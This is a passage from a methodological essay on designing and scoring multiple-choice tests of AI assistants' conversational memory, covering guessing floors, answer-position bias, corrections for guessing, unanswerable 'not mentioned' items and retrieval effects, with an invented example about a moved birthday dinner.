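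Researchers who study copyright have a similar problem when they test whether a model was trained on a particular book, because a model can pick out the right passage without having been trained on it. *DE-COP* (2024) gives the model a passage from the book along with paraphrases and asks which is the exact text. A model trained on the book should recognise the wording.

A model might also choose the original passage because it is better written, or because the paraphrases sound machine-written. *DE-COP* therefore runs the same test on books published in 2023 or later, which the models it studied could not have been trained on. Their accuracy on these books is the baseline for choosing correctly without having seen the text. The models chose correctly much more often for books that were probably in their training data.

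This control works well against faults that affect both groups of books equally. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the published datasets contained error messages and half-finished sentences, and that the paraphrases ranged from 20% to 250% of the length of the original. A model could sometimes find the original by its length. If this happens just as often with new books, it raises the floor as well as the score, and the difference between them is still informative. But if the paraphrases of the older books are worse, the difference is partly an artefact of their quality.

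*Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to single passages. Claude 2 paraphrases each of 600 passages three times, and the tested model sees the four versions in all 24 possible orders. The score is the share of orders in which it picks the original. Using every order cancels any preference for a particular letter. A memory test can do the same, but four orders that put the correct answer in each position once would remove most of that bias with a sixth as many queries.

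A control based on publication dates also works only for models trained before the books came out. Books from 2023 worked for the models that *DE-COP* tested, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on them. And new books differ from old ones in other ways, such as their subjects and how often other people have quoted them. Testing memory of a conversation is easier, because the tester can delete the passage and ask the same question again.

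## Scoring the answers and allowing for guesses

Once a tester has measured the guessing floor, they can estimate how much of a score comes from memory. But the score itself can be wrong if the model favours certain answer letters or if the software misreads the model's replies.

### Where to put the key

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, showed how strongly older models favoured certain options. They moved the correct answer to the same letter in every MMLU question and ran the test again. Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the correct answers in their original places, 68.2% when they were all A, and 41.2% when they were all D.

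Newer models are generally less affected by the position of the correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 3.6 points with that position. The accuracy of the small Qwen3-1.7B varied by 15.3 points, or 56.9 when the prompt included five worked examples. Models that reasoned at length before answering showed almost no position bias. In Chinese, however, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points, which matters for memory tests such as CUE-Mem, whose conversations are in Chinese.

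Those figures come from knowledge questions that good models can mostly answer. The bias is probably worse when a model has to guess, as in a no-history run. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between pairs of options and found the bias mainly where a model found both options about equally attractive. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the options from legal questions without the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option only about 9% of the time. This happened with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters and digits as labels, so the bias was against the first position, not the letter A. If too many keys came first, this model's floor would look much lower than it really is.

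The remedy is to put the right answer in each position equally often, in the control runs as well as the main test. A model that writes the questions can't be relied on to balance the positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that most models tended to put the right answer under A in mathematics questions.

One run with balanced keys is usually enough for an overall score. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), the score from such a run was very close to the average of four runs that put the key in each position in turn. Anyone interpreting individual items should use all four positions, as Zheng and colleagues do by moving every option along one place at a time.

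Counting how often a system chooses each letter is useful only alongside a count of how often each letter is the correct answer. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D for 22 of 50 questions, and A and B for eight each. Part of this apparent strong preference for the last option came from the test itself. The system got 42 questions right, so at most eight of its D answers were wrong, and D must have been the correct answer at least 14 times.

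The developers then asked each question in three orders and took a majority vote. Accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, a difference of two answers. Voting is a sensible way to improve a product, but a test should average the scores from the three orders instead, because a user who asks about Marta's dinner will ask only once.

### Reading the replies

A program has to work out which option the model chose. In CUE-Mem, by Hu and colleagues, it takes the letter from A to D at the start of the reply or, if there is none, the first such letter that stands alone. In an English test, a rule like this could count the reply "A choir rehearsal" as option A when the choir rehearsal is option B.

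It is safer to have the model put its answer in a fixed field, as RECON does. If a reply still doesn't fit the format, Moharir and colleagues ask up to three more times and then record an abstention, but this mixes formatting failures with deliberate refusals.

A tester should report four counts: right, wrong, declined and unreadable. Suppose two systems both score 60%. One picked a wrong option the remaining 40% of the time, while the other picked a wrong option 10% of the time and gave an unreadable reply 30% of the time. The second system may only need a clearer prompt.

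### The correction for guessing

Let *k* be the share of facts that the system knows, *g* the guessing floor and *p* the accuracy on the test. The system gets the known facts right and guesses the rest, and a fraction *g* of those guesses are right:

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

In the invented test of items like Marta's, the system scored 74% and the floor was 31%, so *k* is 0.43/0.69, or 0.62. With the relevant passages removed from the history, the system still scored 42%. Using 42% for *g* gives a *k* of 0.55, which is a better estimate of how often the system used the specific remark.

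Published corrections often set *g* to one divided by the number of options. *MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual arts, does this. With four options, this would raise the 0.62 to 0.65 by counting some correct guesses as memory. The error is larger when the true floor is higher.

The table shows Qwen3.6's corrected results on CUE-Mem, using the floor that Hu and colleagues measured for each kind of question. The last column shows results from the oracle-evidence run, corrected in the same way.

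| Questions about | Floor | Full history | *k* | *k* with oracle evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete facts, stated or shown openly | 31.7% | 80.1% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Recommendations, from background clues | 30.8% | 49.0% | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Concrete facts, from background clues | 23.8% | 27.0% | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The model's raw scores are 49.0% on recommendations and 27.0% on background facts, which makes it look about half as good at background facts. After correction for guessing, its score on background facts is about a sixth of its score on recommendations. That corrected score of 0.04 may even be due to chance, because 3.2 points above the guessing rate is a small gap for a few hundred questions, and GPT-5.4-mini's result on the same questions corrects to 0.01.

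The oracle column also affects how to interpret the recommendation score, because *k* was only 0.53 even with the right evidence. The model therefore achieved about half of what was possible on recommendations, but almost none of what was possible on background facts.

### When a system knows part of the answer

The correction assumes that the system either knows a fact outright or guesses as if it had no history. This doesn't hold for Marta's second assistant, which remembers only that the dinner clashed with something in her sister's schedule. It can rule out the full restaurant and the late train, but it has to guess between the choir rehearsal and the hospital shift.

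On a test made up of such items, this assistant would score 50%. With a floor of 25%, *k* is 0.33, the same as if the assistant had memorized a third of the facts and guessed at random on the rest, even though it actually has only partial information about every item.

The correction is also inaccurate if the system tends to remember the facts that are easiest or hardest to guess. Suppose guessers get half of the items right 50% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time, so the floor is 30%. A system that remembers only the easy half scores 55%, which gives a *k* of 0.36, while one that remembers only the hard half scores 75%, which gives a *k* of 0.64, even though both remember half of the facts. A tester can reduce this error by repeating the no-history run, grouping the items by how often guessers get them right, and correcting each group separately.

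### Signal detection

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study memory and perception, allows for partial knowledge. It assumes that the system has some amount of evidence for each option and picks the option with the most. The evidence varies around zero for wrong options and around a higher value for the key. This higher value is called d′ ("d-prime") and is measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the key looks no better than the other options.

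For yes-or-no questions, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often the system says yes when it should, F is how often it says yes when it shouldn't, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In Chauvet's experiment, the model accepted 46% of the words it had studied and 41% to 50% of those it hadn't. This puts d′ between −0.10 and 0.13, so the model could hardly tell the two apart.

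With *m* options to choose from, the probability of picking the key is

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The integral averages the probability that all the wrong options have less evidence than the key over every possible amount of evidence *x* for the key. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) used it to convert models' accuracy on 2,000 four-option trivia questions into d′. The next table converts in the other direction, from a d′ of 1 to accuracy.

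| Number of options | Accuracy if d′ is 1 | *k* from the guessing correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.34 |

If memory is a matter of degree, *k* falls as the tester adds options, even though the model's memory hasn't changed, so d′ is better for comparing tests with different numbers of options. For a single test, *k* is easier to explain, and both measures rank systems in the same order.

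The tester can't tell from a single accuracy figure which account is right, since 55% on four options fits both a *k* of 0.40 and a d′ of 1. But the tester can remove two wrong options at random from each item and run the test again. A system that knows 40% of the facts and guesses the rest should now score 70%, while one with a d′ of 1 should score 76%. Distinguishing between these two scores requires at least several hundred items.

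The integral also assumes that the system is not biased toward any answer position, which is another reason to rotate the position of the correct answer. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) gives a more complicated method that estimates bias and sensitivity together.

### Taking points off for wrong answers

Some tests penalise wrong answers instead of correcting the total afterwards. On RECON's single-answer questions, which have six options, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.2, and declining earns nothing. Blind guessing then earns nothing on average:

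(1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × −0.2) = 0

For a system that answers every question, this gives the same result as the guessing correction with a floor of one in six. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, uses the same rule for any number of options and sets the penalty at one divided by the number of wrong options.

The penalty brings the average score from blind guessing to zero, but guessing from partial knowledge still gains points on average. A system that has narrowed the six options to two scores an average of (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −0.2), or +0.4. One that has ruled out only one option averages +0.04. The best strategy is therefore to answer whenever there is any reason to prefer one option.

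A tester who doesn't want to reward 50/50 guesses needs a larger penalty. If a wrong answer subtracts *w* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *w*/(1 + *w*). A penalty of 1 sets that threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%.

Models don't necessarily follow the best strategy. RECON's instructions state the points but also tell the model to abstain if it can't determine the answer, and the search-based systems abstained on 44% to 49% of all questions. A penalised score therefore measures caution as well as memory, and it should appear next to plain accuracy. Among the models that read the whole case file, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy (22.4%) but abstained on 37.6% of questions. GPT-5.1 was right slightly less often (20.3%), abstained on 13.6% and had the highest score. (RECON also gives partial credit on some other question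 formats, so the penalty may not be the whole reason.)

Balepur and colleagues point out that examiners rarely penalise guesses because the penalty can make students anxious, a concern they don't think applies to language models. They also suggest elimination scoring, in which the test-taker crosses out wrong options and stops when unsure. This would suit memory tests well because the tester could see how much the model had remembered. For example, Marta's second assistant could cross out the restaurant and the train and then stop.

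### Which wrong options the system picks

Wrong answers can show whether a system was guessing when it didn't know. In the invented 400-item test used earlier to illustrate types of wrong options, the system scored 61% and the floor was 26%. The correction gives a *k* of 0.47, which implies that the system guessed on the other 53% of items. If it did, its wrong choices should follow the same pattern as in the no-history run.

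| Wrong option | Expected from guessing | Chosen by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Detail from another event | 12% | 21% |
| Likely guess | 15% | 6% |
| Near miss | 13% | 12% |

The system mixed up events and chose the likely guesses less than half as often as expected. It must have had some basis for rejecting them, so it probably kept at least part of the history for more than 47% of the items.

Repeating an item with the options in different orders also helps identify guesses. If the model picks a different answer each time, it is probably guessing. If it keeps picking the same wrong answer, it may have a false memory or simply find that answer the most plausible. Checking what the model chose without the history will often show which explanation is right.

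Few published tests include this kind of analysis. For example, Moharir and colleagues label each wrong option with the mistake behind it, but they report accuracy and abstentions, not how often systems made each mistake.

### Scores below the floor

Qwen3.6 with MemoryOS scored 2.7% on CUE-Mem's concrete background facts, where the floor is 23.8%. The correction gives it a *k* of −0.28, but the share of facts a system knows cannot be negative.

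The CUE-Mem paper doesn't give a cause, even in its appendices, but several details support the earlier suggestion that Qwen often declined to choose. On questions about background clues, Qwen with MemoryOS chose the option saying that the history didn't contain the information 99.6% of the time when that was the right answer. The questions about concrete facts had no such option. If Qwen replied in words that it didn't know, the program would probably have found no letter and marked the reply wrong.

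GPT-5.4-mini with MemoryOS also chose "not in the history" 99.6% of the time when that option was available. But it scored 39.1% on the concrete facts, well above its floor of 27.6%, so it evidently picked an answer when it had to. This difference between the models fits *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether language models share human illusions about time, in which Qwen was the only model family that often explicitly refused to select an answer.

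If Qwen knew none of the background facts and its guesses were right at the usual rate for chance, a score of 2.7% would mean that it chose an option for only about 11% of the questions. A count of unusable replies would confirm or refute this, but the paper doesn't report one.

A score can also fall below the floor because the history makes a wrong option more attractive, as seems to have happened with PersonaMem's requests for something new. That is unlikely here, because Qwen would have had to pick a wrong option 97% of the time. A tester who sees a score below the floor should count the unusable replies first and then check whether the wrong answers cluster on one type of option.

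A system that knows nothing can also get a small negative value of *k* through bad luck. The tester should report such values unchanged, because replacing them with zero makes the average over several weak results too high.

### How precise the score is

If a system gets 74 of 100 independent items right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 65% to 82%. The interval for *k* is wider because the floor is uncertain too. If the floor of 31% also comes from 100 items, the interval for *k* runs from about 0.49 to 0.76. If the tester asks each item in four orders, they should average the four results for each item before calculating the interval, because there are still only 100 independent items.

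Questions about the same person or story are rarely independent. If a memory system writes a poor summary of Marta's history, it will probably miss several questions about her. RECON has this problem because its 1,414 evaluated questions come from only 24 case files, an average of 58.9 per file.

Moharir and colleagues measured how much more alike two results from the same file were than two from different files. This intraclass correlation (ρ) was 0.07, which sounds negligible. But its effect grows with the number of questions per file, *m*:

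design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 57.9 × 0.07 ≈ 5.1

Dividing 1,414 by 5.1 gives about 280, so the test carries as much information as 280 independent questions.

To account for similarities between questions from the same case file, the researchers drew 24 files at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores from all the questions in those files. They did this 10,000 times. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 20.3%, with an interval of 15.8% to 25.4%. Treating the questions as independent would have given an interval of roughly 18% to 22%. The researchers warn that even the wider interval is probably a little too narrow, because 24 files are few for this method. GPT-5.1's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro in penalised score was well within the uncertainty.

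CUE-Mem has 2,674 questions about 20 users, or about 134 per user. If its correlation were also 0.07, the questions would give only about as much information as 260 independent ones. Hu and colleagues report intervals for a sample of five users, but they redraw only the questions, so, as they acknowledge, the intervals don't cover how much the results might change with different users.

Each additional question about the same user adds less information. With a correlation of 0.07, even an unlimited number of questions about Marta would give no more information than about 14 independent ones. To measure an accuracy of around 74% to within five percentage points, a tester needs about 300 independent questions. At 20 questions per user, this requires roughly 690 questions across 35 users.

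## Offering "not mentioned" as an answer

So far, the question about Marta's dinner has had four reasons for moving it as options, and no way to decline to choose one. This format can't show whether the model would admit that it had forgotten, or whether it would notice that Marta never mentioned something. Adding "not mentioned" to the options helps, but the score then depends on how cautious the model is as well as on what it remembers.

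### What forcing an answer hides

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026) uses a strict form of forced choice. Under its instructions, the model must not guess beyond the dialogue, but must pick one of four letters even when the dialogue doesn't contain enough information. A model that has lost the relevant passage can't follow both instructions.

Forced choice is good at detecting weak memories. An assistant that only faintly remembers the choir will still pick the rehearsal more often than chance. If it can answer "not mentioned", it may do that instead, and then it looks the same as an assistant that remembers nothing. But a forced test can't distinguish an assistant that would invent a reason for Marta from one that would tell her it doesn't remember.

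A tester can measure both by asking each question twice in separate sessions, once with permission to decline and once without. Suppose a model declines 100 questions when allowed to, and the guessing floor on those questions is 31%. If it gets 50 of them right when forced to answer, the correction for guessing gives a *k* of 0.28, so the model had retained useful information about many of the facts it declined to give. If it gets only 31 right, it did no better than guessing, and declining was appropriate.

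### An option or a separate response

If "not mentioned" is one of the listed options, the program only has to read a letter. A test can instead let the model decline outside the list, either in its own words or in a dedicated field, as in RECON, where declining also avoids the penalty for a wrong answer.

If models can decline in their own words, the test needs a rule for what counts as declining. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) follows LoCoMo's original rule of giving credit if the reply contains "no information available". For nearly all of the same questions, *EdgeMem* gives credit only if the whole reply is "Not mentioned in the conversation." A model that answers "Marta never told me that" would fail under both rules.

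Listing "not mentioned" as an option makes answers easier to score, but it changes the score a model can get by guessing. If one of four options is "not mentioned", a model that never chooses it has a one in three chance of guessing the answer to an answerable question. A cautious model will choose "not mentioned" instead of guessing, and score close to zero on these questions. The tester should therefore remove that option when measuring how easily the answerable questions can be guessed.

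The wording also matters because "not mentioned" is a claim about the history, while "I don't know" is a claim about the model's knowledge. An assistant that has lost the whole history can honestly answer "I don't know", but it has no basis for answering that Marta never mentioned something. Most tests give the same credit for either answer. Offering both would be more informative, especially when testing a system that can search the complete transcript.

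### Writing a question with no answer

Hu and colleagues write the false premises in CUE-Mem's refusal questions by changing one detail of a real memory. The true fact then serves as a tempting wrong option, and the right option is always "The history does not specify".

They use eight kinds of change. The examples about Marta are invented, and the last assumes that a piano is audible behind her evening voice messages.

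| Change | Question | Lure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | Why did Marta move her brother's birthday dinner? | A choir rehearsal |
| Wrong detail | Why did Marta move her sister's graduation dinner? | A choir rehearsal |
| Wrong category | On which day did her sister have orchestra practice? | Friday |
| Unsupported association | On which day did her sister go to church? | Friday |
| Reversed attitude | Why does her sister dislike the choir? | It clashed with her birthday dinner |
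| Invented event | Why did Marta cancel her sister's party? | A choir rehearsal |
| Wrong occasion | Why was Marta late for her sister's dinner? | Her train was late |
| Overclaim from background clues | How often did Marta say she plays the piano? | Most evenings |

A full item based on the wrong person could have the stem "Why did Marta move her brother's birthday dinner?" and these options:

- A. A choir rehearsal clashed with it.
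- B. The restaurant was fully booked.
- C. A hospital shift clashed with it.
- D. The conversations don't say.

The correct answer is D. An assistant that didn't record whose birthday it was will probably choose A. Before using the question, the tester has to search the entire history for a birthday dinner for the brother, because a single mention could make D wrong.

The change should leave the question without an answer, but some changes only make the answer less certain. In one CUE-Mem example, kitchen sounds and a few remarks suggest that a user normally stir-fries fresh ingredients. The question asks what style of cooking she tends toward when she cooks for a gathering of friends, and the answer marked correct is that the history doesn't specify. But one could reasonably infer that she cooks for friends the way she usually cooks. Marta's item leaves less room for such an inference, because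 her sister's rehearsal is no evidence about her brother's dinner.

### Facts that the model never saw

*GroupChat-Bench* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark first released as DialSim, builds unanswerable questions from scripts of *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. The model receives only the scenes with one main character, such as Ross in *Friends*. If the evidence for a question occurs only in scenes without that character, or hasn't come up yet, the right answer is "I don't know", which is the fifth option on every question.

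These questions read naturally because most of them have a real answer somewhere in the script. But models may know the shows from training, so Kim and colleagues give the characters new names and, in a harder version, swap the characters' names with each other. Six memory systems scored 1.2 to 4.3 points higher with the original names than with the new ones, and 1.2 to 3.2 points lower with the swapped names.

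Unanswerable questions make up 5% to 17% of the available pool, depending on the show, but Kim and colleagues sample enough of them to fill 20% of the test. A system that always answers "I don't know" then scores 20%, the same as random guessing among five options.

This also helps interpret the run without any history, where accuracy ranged from 21.4% to 32.3%. A model that always answered that it didn't know would have scored 20%. To reach 32.3%, a model must have answered at least 15% of the answerable questions correctly, by guessing or by recognising the show.

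### The refusal phrase is a cue

In CUE-Mem, the option "The history does not specify" appears only in questions where it is correct. A program that always chose this option when it appeared would score 100% on the refusal questions without reading anything else.

Hu and colleagues exempted all 819 refusal questions from their filter for guessable items because the phrase "not mentioned" can give the answer away. Without the history, Qwen3.6 chose that answer in 74.9% of the questions with lures based on openly stated or shown facts, and in 70.9% of those with lures based on background clues. GPT-5.4-mini's rate was lower but still well above the 25% expected by chance, so the filter might have removed many of these questions.

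The exemption also makes sense because a model with no history is right to choose "not mentioned". A high score in this run therefore isn't evidence of a faulty item, and the usual correction for guessing doesn't apply. The phrase can still give away the answer if it appears only when it is correct, and including it as a wrong option in answerable questions fixes this.

### When forgetting looks like good judgement

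In CUE-Mem, the systems were much better at refusing when the lure was harder to perceive. Averaged over seven memory systems, Qwen3.6's refusal accuracy rose from 63.2% with openly stated or shown facts to 97.2% with background clues. GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 38.1% to 80.2%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to inaccessible memories rather than to a better sense of what the history supports. The systems often failed to find the background clues, which made them less likely to choose the lure.

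The differences between memory systems support this. The next table gives the results for facts that were openly stated or shown. Recall is the average over the three tasks with an answer in the history. The table omits two systems that did about as well as the full history.

| Memory system | Qwen3.6 recall | Qwen3.6 refusal | GPT-5.4-mini recall | GPT-5.4-mini refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 76.9% | 48.4% | 72.4% | 16.7% |
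| Simple search | 72.2% | 62.8% | 70.4% | 29.0% |
| A-Mem | 67.6% | 66.1% | 74.2% | 39.6% |
| Generative Agents | 49.9% | 77.0% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| MemoryOS | 32.3% | 91.0% | 34.9% | 97.8% |

With Qwen3.6, the lower a system's recall, the higher its refusal score. MemoryOS has the best refusal score and by far the worst recall. A-Mem with GPT-5.4-mini is more encouraging because it beat the full history on both measures, as we would expect if its judgement had improved.

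An experiment with image captions is stronger evidence because it changed how much of the background was available to the systems. When Hu and colleagues replaced brief captions with detailed ones, Qwen3.6's average recall of concrete background facts rose from 10.3% to 47.2%, but its refusal accuracy with lures from the background fell from 82.0% to 67.6% (the paper's main text gives a slightly larger fall). So the systems misused the clues more often once they had access to them.

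### LoCoMo's adversarial category

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee et al., 2024), which introduced the LoCoMo benchmark, describes its adversarial questions as designed to trick the model into a wrong answer. The model is supposed to recognise that these questions are unanswerable. They make up 446 of the benchmark's 1,986 questions.

The original results already show recall and refusal moving in opposite directions. The table gives GPT-3.5-turbo's scores as its context window grows.

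| Window (tokens) | Questions answered by one session | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 23.8 | 34.8 |
| 8,000 | 38.5 | 28.7 |
| 12,000 | 45.7 | 21.5 |
| 16,000 | 52.6 | 14.8 |

Maharana and colleagues conclude that long contexts easily mislead models into fabricating answers, and note that models often attribute events to the wrong speaker. People scored 95.1 and 89.4 on the same two kinds of question, so a good memory doesn't have to make someone worse at declining questions whose answers aren't mentioned.

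Kyrkewood argues in *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) that the scoring rule rewards a system for deleting content. One method in the study cut off most of the older conversation. It correctly answered only 17.1% of the answerable questions, but between 72% and 86% of the adversarial ones, depending on the conversation. Including the adversarial questions would have raised its overall score to 30.5%.

A program that replies "no information available" to every question would get all 446 adversarial questions right and score about 22.5 overall. That is higher than two of the models in the original LoCoMo results, Mistral-7B (18.7) and Llama-2-70B (18.4).

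Kyrkewood leaves the category out of the main results for this reason. That prevents deletion from raising the score, but it also discards the only LoCoMo questions designed to test whether a system can tell that something wasn't said. It would be better to report refusal and recall side by side without ever averaging them.

Published scores for this category are also hard to compare. Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, found that 444 of the category's 446 questions have no reference answer, and that a scoring script in Mem0's code marks any reply wrong when the reference is empty, even a correct refusal. Tanguturi's company promotes a rival benchmark, but anyone can check the script. *Mem0* (2025) leaves the category out because its questions lack reference answers, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) also excludes it.

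Sources disagree about whether the questions are unanswerable. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) says they aren't and quotes "self-care is important" as one of their reference answers. Tanguturi lists that answer under a different category, so the paper's labels are probably mixed up.

Including adversarial questions can change the overall score considerably. *Scalaris* (2026) reports 98.65% accuracy on them, which raises its overall accuracy from 90.77% to 92.55%. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy on adversarial questions with a step that verifies answers and regenerates them where necessary. Its overall score with that step was 60.4%, compared with 46.9% for the best method without it, and the paper attributes the gain to better abstention.

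### Invented memories

A user can also state the false premise as if it were a shared memory. Marta might ask, "Remember when I moved the dinner because of my sister's fencing lesson?" *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 questions of this kind, based on plausible but false versions of memories from LoCoMo. Several of the researchers behind it also worked on CUE-Mem. A language model scores each reply from 0, if the assistant goes along with the false memory, to 100, if it fully resists.

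GPT-4o-mini scored 68.5 without any memory and between 22 and 27 with each of four memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 26.4 to between 14 and 17. So Gemini usually accepted invented memories even when it had no memories, and adding a memory system made this worse.

The drop for GPT-4o-mini is harder to interpret, because a model with no memory has no basis for confirming any shared past, true or false, and might have rejected true memories just as often. Including true memories in the questions would show whether the model can distinguish them from false ones.

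### Items with no correct option

Models don't reliably object when the right answer is "not mentioned" but that option is missing. In *When All Options Are Wrong* (2024), Góral and Wiśnios gave older models simple addition problems with two wrong options and counted how often a model rejected both or supplied the correct sum.

GPT-4o did so 6.7% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 14.0% and Llama-3.1-405B 54.7%. All three usually chose correctly when the right sum was listed (80% to 100%), so most of these failures weren't due to weak arithmetic. A hint that the answer might not be among the options raised Gemini's rate to 88.1% but lowered GPT-4o's to 0.4%. The instruction "You must choose exactly one option" also had no consistent effect, and Llama's rate rose to 88.8% with it.

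Training models to follow instructions may be part of the cause. Before such training, Qwen-Math-7B handled 96.5% of these questions well, but the version trained to follow instructions handled only 8%. Fifty human participants, who could write their own answers, also had some trouble, spotting an average of two out of three trick questions.

The exact rates are out of date, but Kwon found similar behaviour in newer models in a 2026 experiment with a compulsory answer field. In a memory test, a wrong choice on an item with a faulty key is therefore weak evidence about the model's memory, because the model may have remembered the fact, found no matching option and picked one anyway.

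### Pairing each question with an answerable twin

The best remedy is to pair every unanswerable question with an answerable one that looks almost the same, and give credit only if the system gets both right. "Why did Marta move her sister's birthday dinner?" and "Why did Marta move her brother's birthday dinner?" already form such a pair, with the same four options. The correct answer is the choir rehearsal for her sister's dinner and "The conversations don't say" for her brother's.

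The refusal phrase appears in both questions, so its presence no longer reveals the correct answer. The table shows why credit should depend on the model's answers to both questions together.

| Assistant | Average over single questions | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 50% | 0% |
| Remembers everything but never declines | 50% | 0% |
| Chooses at random from the four options | 25% | 6% |
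| Remembers 60% of the facts and otherwise declines | 80% | 60% |

Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) use a design close to this one in *MemFail*. They store profiles of invented people and ask three questions about each profile. Each question is equally likely to name the right person or somebody unrelated. If it names somebody unrelated, the system should decline to answer. For example, the history records that Yuki Tanaka avoids shellfish, and the question asks whether Noah Brooks eats it. When the systems retrieved more memories, the model sometimes said it didn't remember the person but then described somebody else's habits.

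However, the questions about a profile aren't matched with each other, and about a quarter of the profiles would have three questions of the same kind by chance alone. Garg and colleagues also score each question separately.

Pair scoring would probably reverse CUE-Mem's refusal result for Qwen3.6 with the full history. On openly stated or shown facts, the model answered 80.1% of the concrete questions and 48.4% of the refusal questions correctly, so if those questions had been twins, it would have got at least 28.5% of the pairs right. On background clues, it answered 27.0% and 95.8% correctly, so it would have got at most 27.0% of the pairs right. This comparison is rough, because adding a refusal option to the concrete questions would probably lower recall.

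A failed pair can mean that the system forgot the fact, chose the lure, or both. The tester should therefore also report how often the system got only the answerable question right and how often it got only the unanswerable one right. The system answers too readily if the first result is common, and has forgotten too much or is too cautious if the second is common.

The two questions in a pair can still differ in ways that help a guesser. If the altered stems sound stranger than the originals, a model could pick out the unanswerable questions without seeing the history, so the tester should also run the pairs without it. It also helps to generate histories that differ in which relative's dinner Marta moved.

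The closest possible twin keeps the question and options identical but removes the remark about the choir from the history. The right answer then changes from the rehearsal to "The conversations don't say", and the system can't tell from the wording which version it has received. If a test already includes a run with the passage removed, most of the work of making these twins is already done.

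## What a right choice still does not prove

A system can score above chance on a well-built test and still be unable to answer Marta's question without the options in front of it. The options may have led it to the right remark, or a vague memory may have been enough to choose among the four reasons. If the whole transcript was in the prompt, the model only had to read it. An assistant that gives the right reason when asked may also never use it unprompted.

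### Options that help the search

Many memory systems search by meaning. A model converts the query and every saved passage into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, and the system passes the closest matches to the language model. In RECON, Moharir and colleagues divided each case file into about 800 entries, and their simplest search system passed on the 50 closest matches. They included the answer options in the search query to give the search more to match.

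Suppose Marta's message was "Friday's no good after all, she has choir rehearsal. Let's say Wednesday." It doesn't mention a birthday, a dinner or a sister, so a search for "Why did Marta move her sister's birthday dinner?" could easily rank it below messages about restaurants, presents and other people's birthdays. If the query includes the answer options, it also contains "choir rehearsal", and the message moves up the list.

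The wrong options affect the search too. There is a passage about the late train to find, but if Marta never mentioned a full restaurant or a hospital shift, there is none for those options. The model may then see only one passage that matches an option and concerns a change of plan. A relative who asks the assistant about the dinner won't supply four possible reasons, so the test score may be higher than the system's accuracy in ordinary use.

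To check whether the answer options helped the search, the tester can search with the question stem alone, save the passages the search returns, and show the model those passages together with the options. If accuracy is lower than in the ordinary run on the same items, where the query includes the options, then the options helped. The tester can also count how often each search returns the supporting passage, because adding the options to the query can bring in misleading passages as well as useful ones.

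Some systems let the model write its own search queries, and a model that has seen the options can put them in a query. With these systems, the tester should send the question without the options and reveal them only after the search is finished. When the full transcript is in the prompt, there is no separate search to control, but seeing an option such as "choir rehearsal" may still help the model find the right line. In that case, the best comparison is a free-form answer to the same question.

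### How much a list of options adds

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked nine models factual questions with and without answer options. GPT-4o-mini wrote three plausible wrong answers for each question. The last column of the table applies the usual correction for guessing and assumes that guessing alone gets 25% right.

| Model and questions | Free answer | Four options | Corrected for guessing |
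|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.94 |

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short, difficult questions, much harder than those in TriviaQA. Adding answer options nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on SimpleQA, even after correcting for guessing. Some of that gain may come from flaws in the wrong options, which could raise the chance of guessing correctly above 25%. But the models probably also recognised answers that they couldn't produce unaided. In one example, a model answered that Geoffrey Hinton had won a 2010 engineering award that went to Michio Sugeno. A model that only faintly associates Sugeno with the award might still pick his name from a list.

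Options also made the models answer more often. Gemma2-9B, a small open model, gave no real answer to 33.3% of the SimpleQA questions in free text and 1.8% with options.

The options sometimes led a model to miss a question it had answered correctly in free text. GPT-4o did this on 137 questions, about 9% of its correct free-text answers, and GPT-4o-mini did it on 109, about 30%. Some of those free-text answers may have been lucky guesses, but a wrong choice doesn't prove that a model lacks the information.

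The results show that a multiple-choice score can be a poor estimate of how often a model would answer correctly without options. The size of the effect may be quite different for questions about a conversation, such as one about a birthday dinner, because the questions here tested general knowledge acquired in training, and the models are now old.

### When a vague memory is enough

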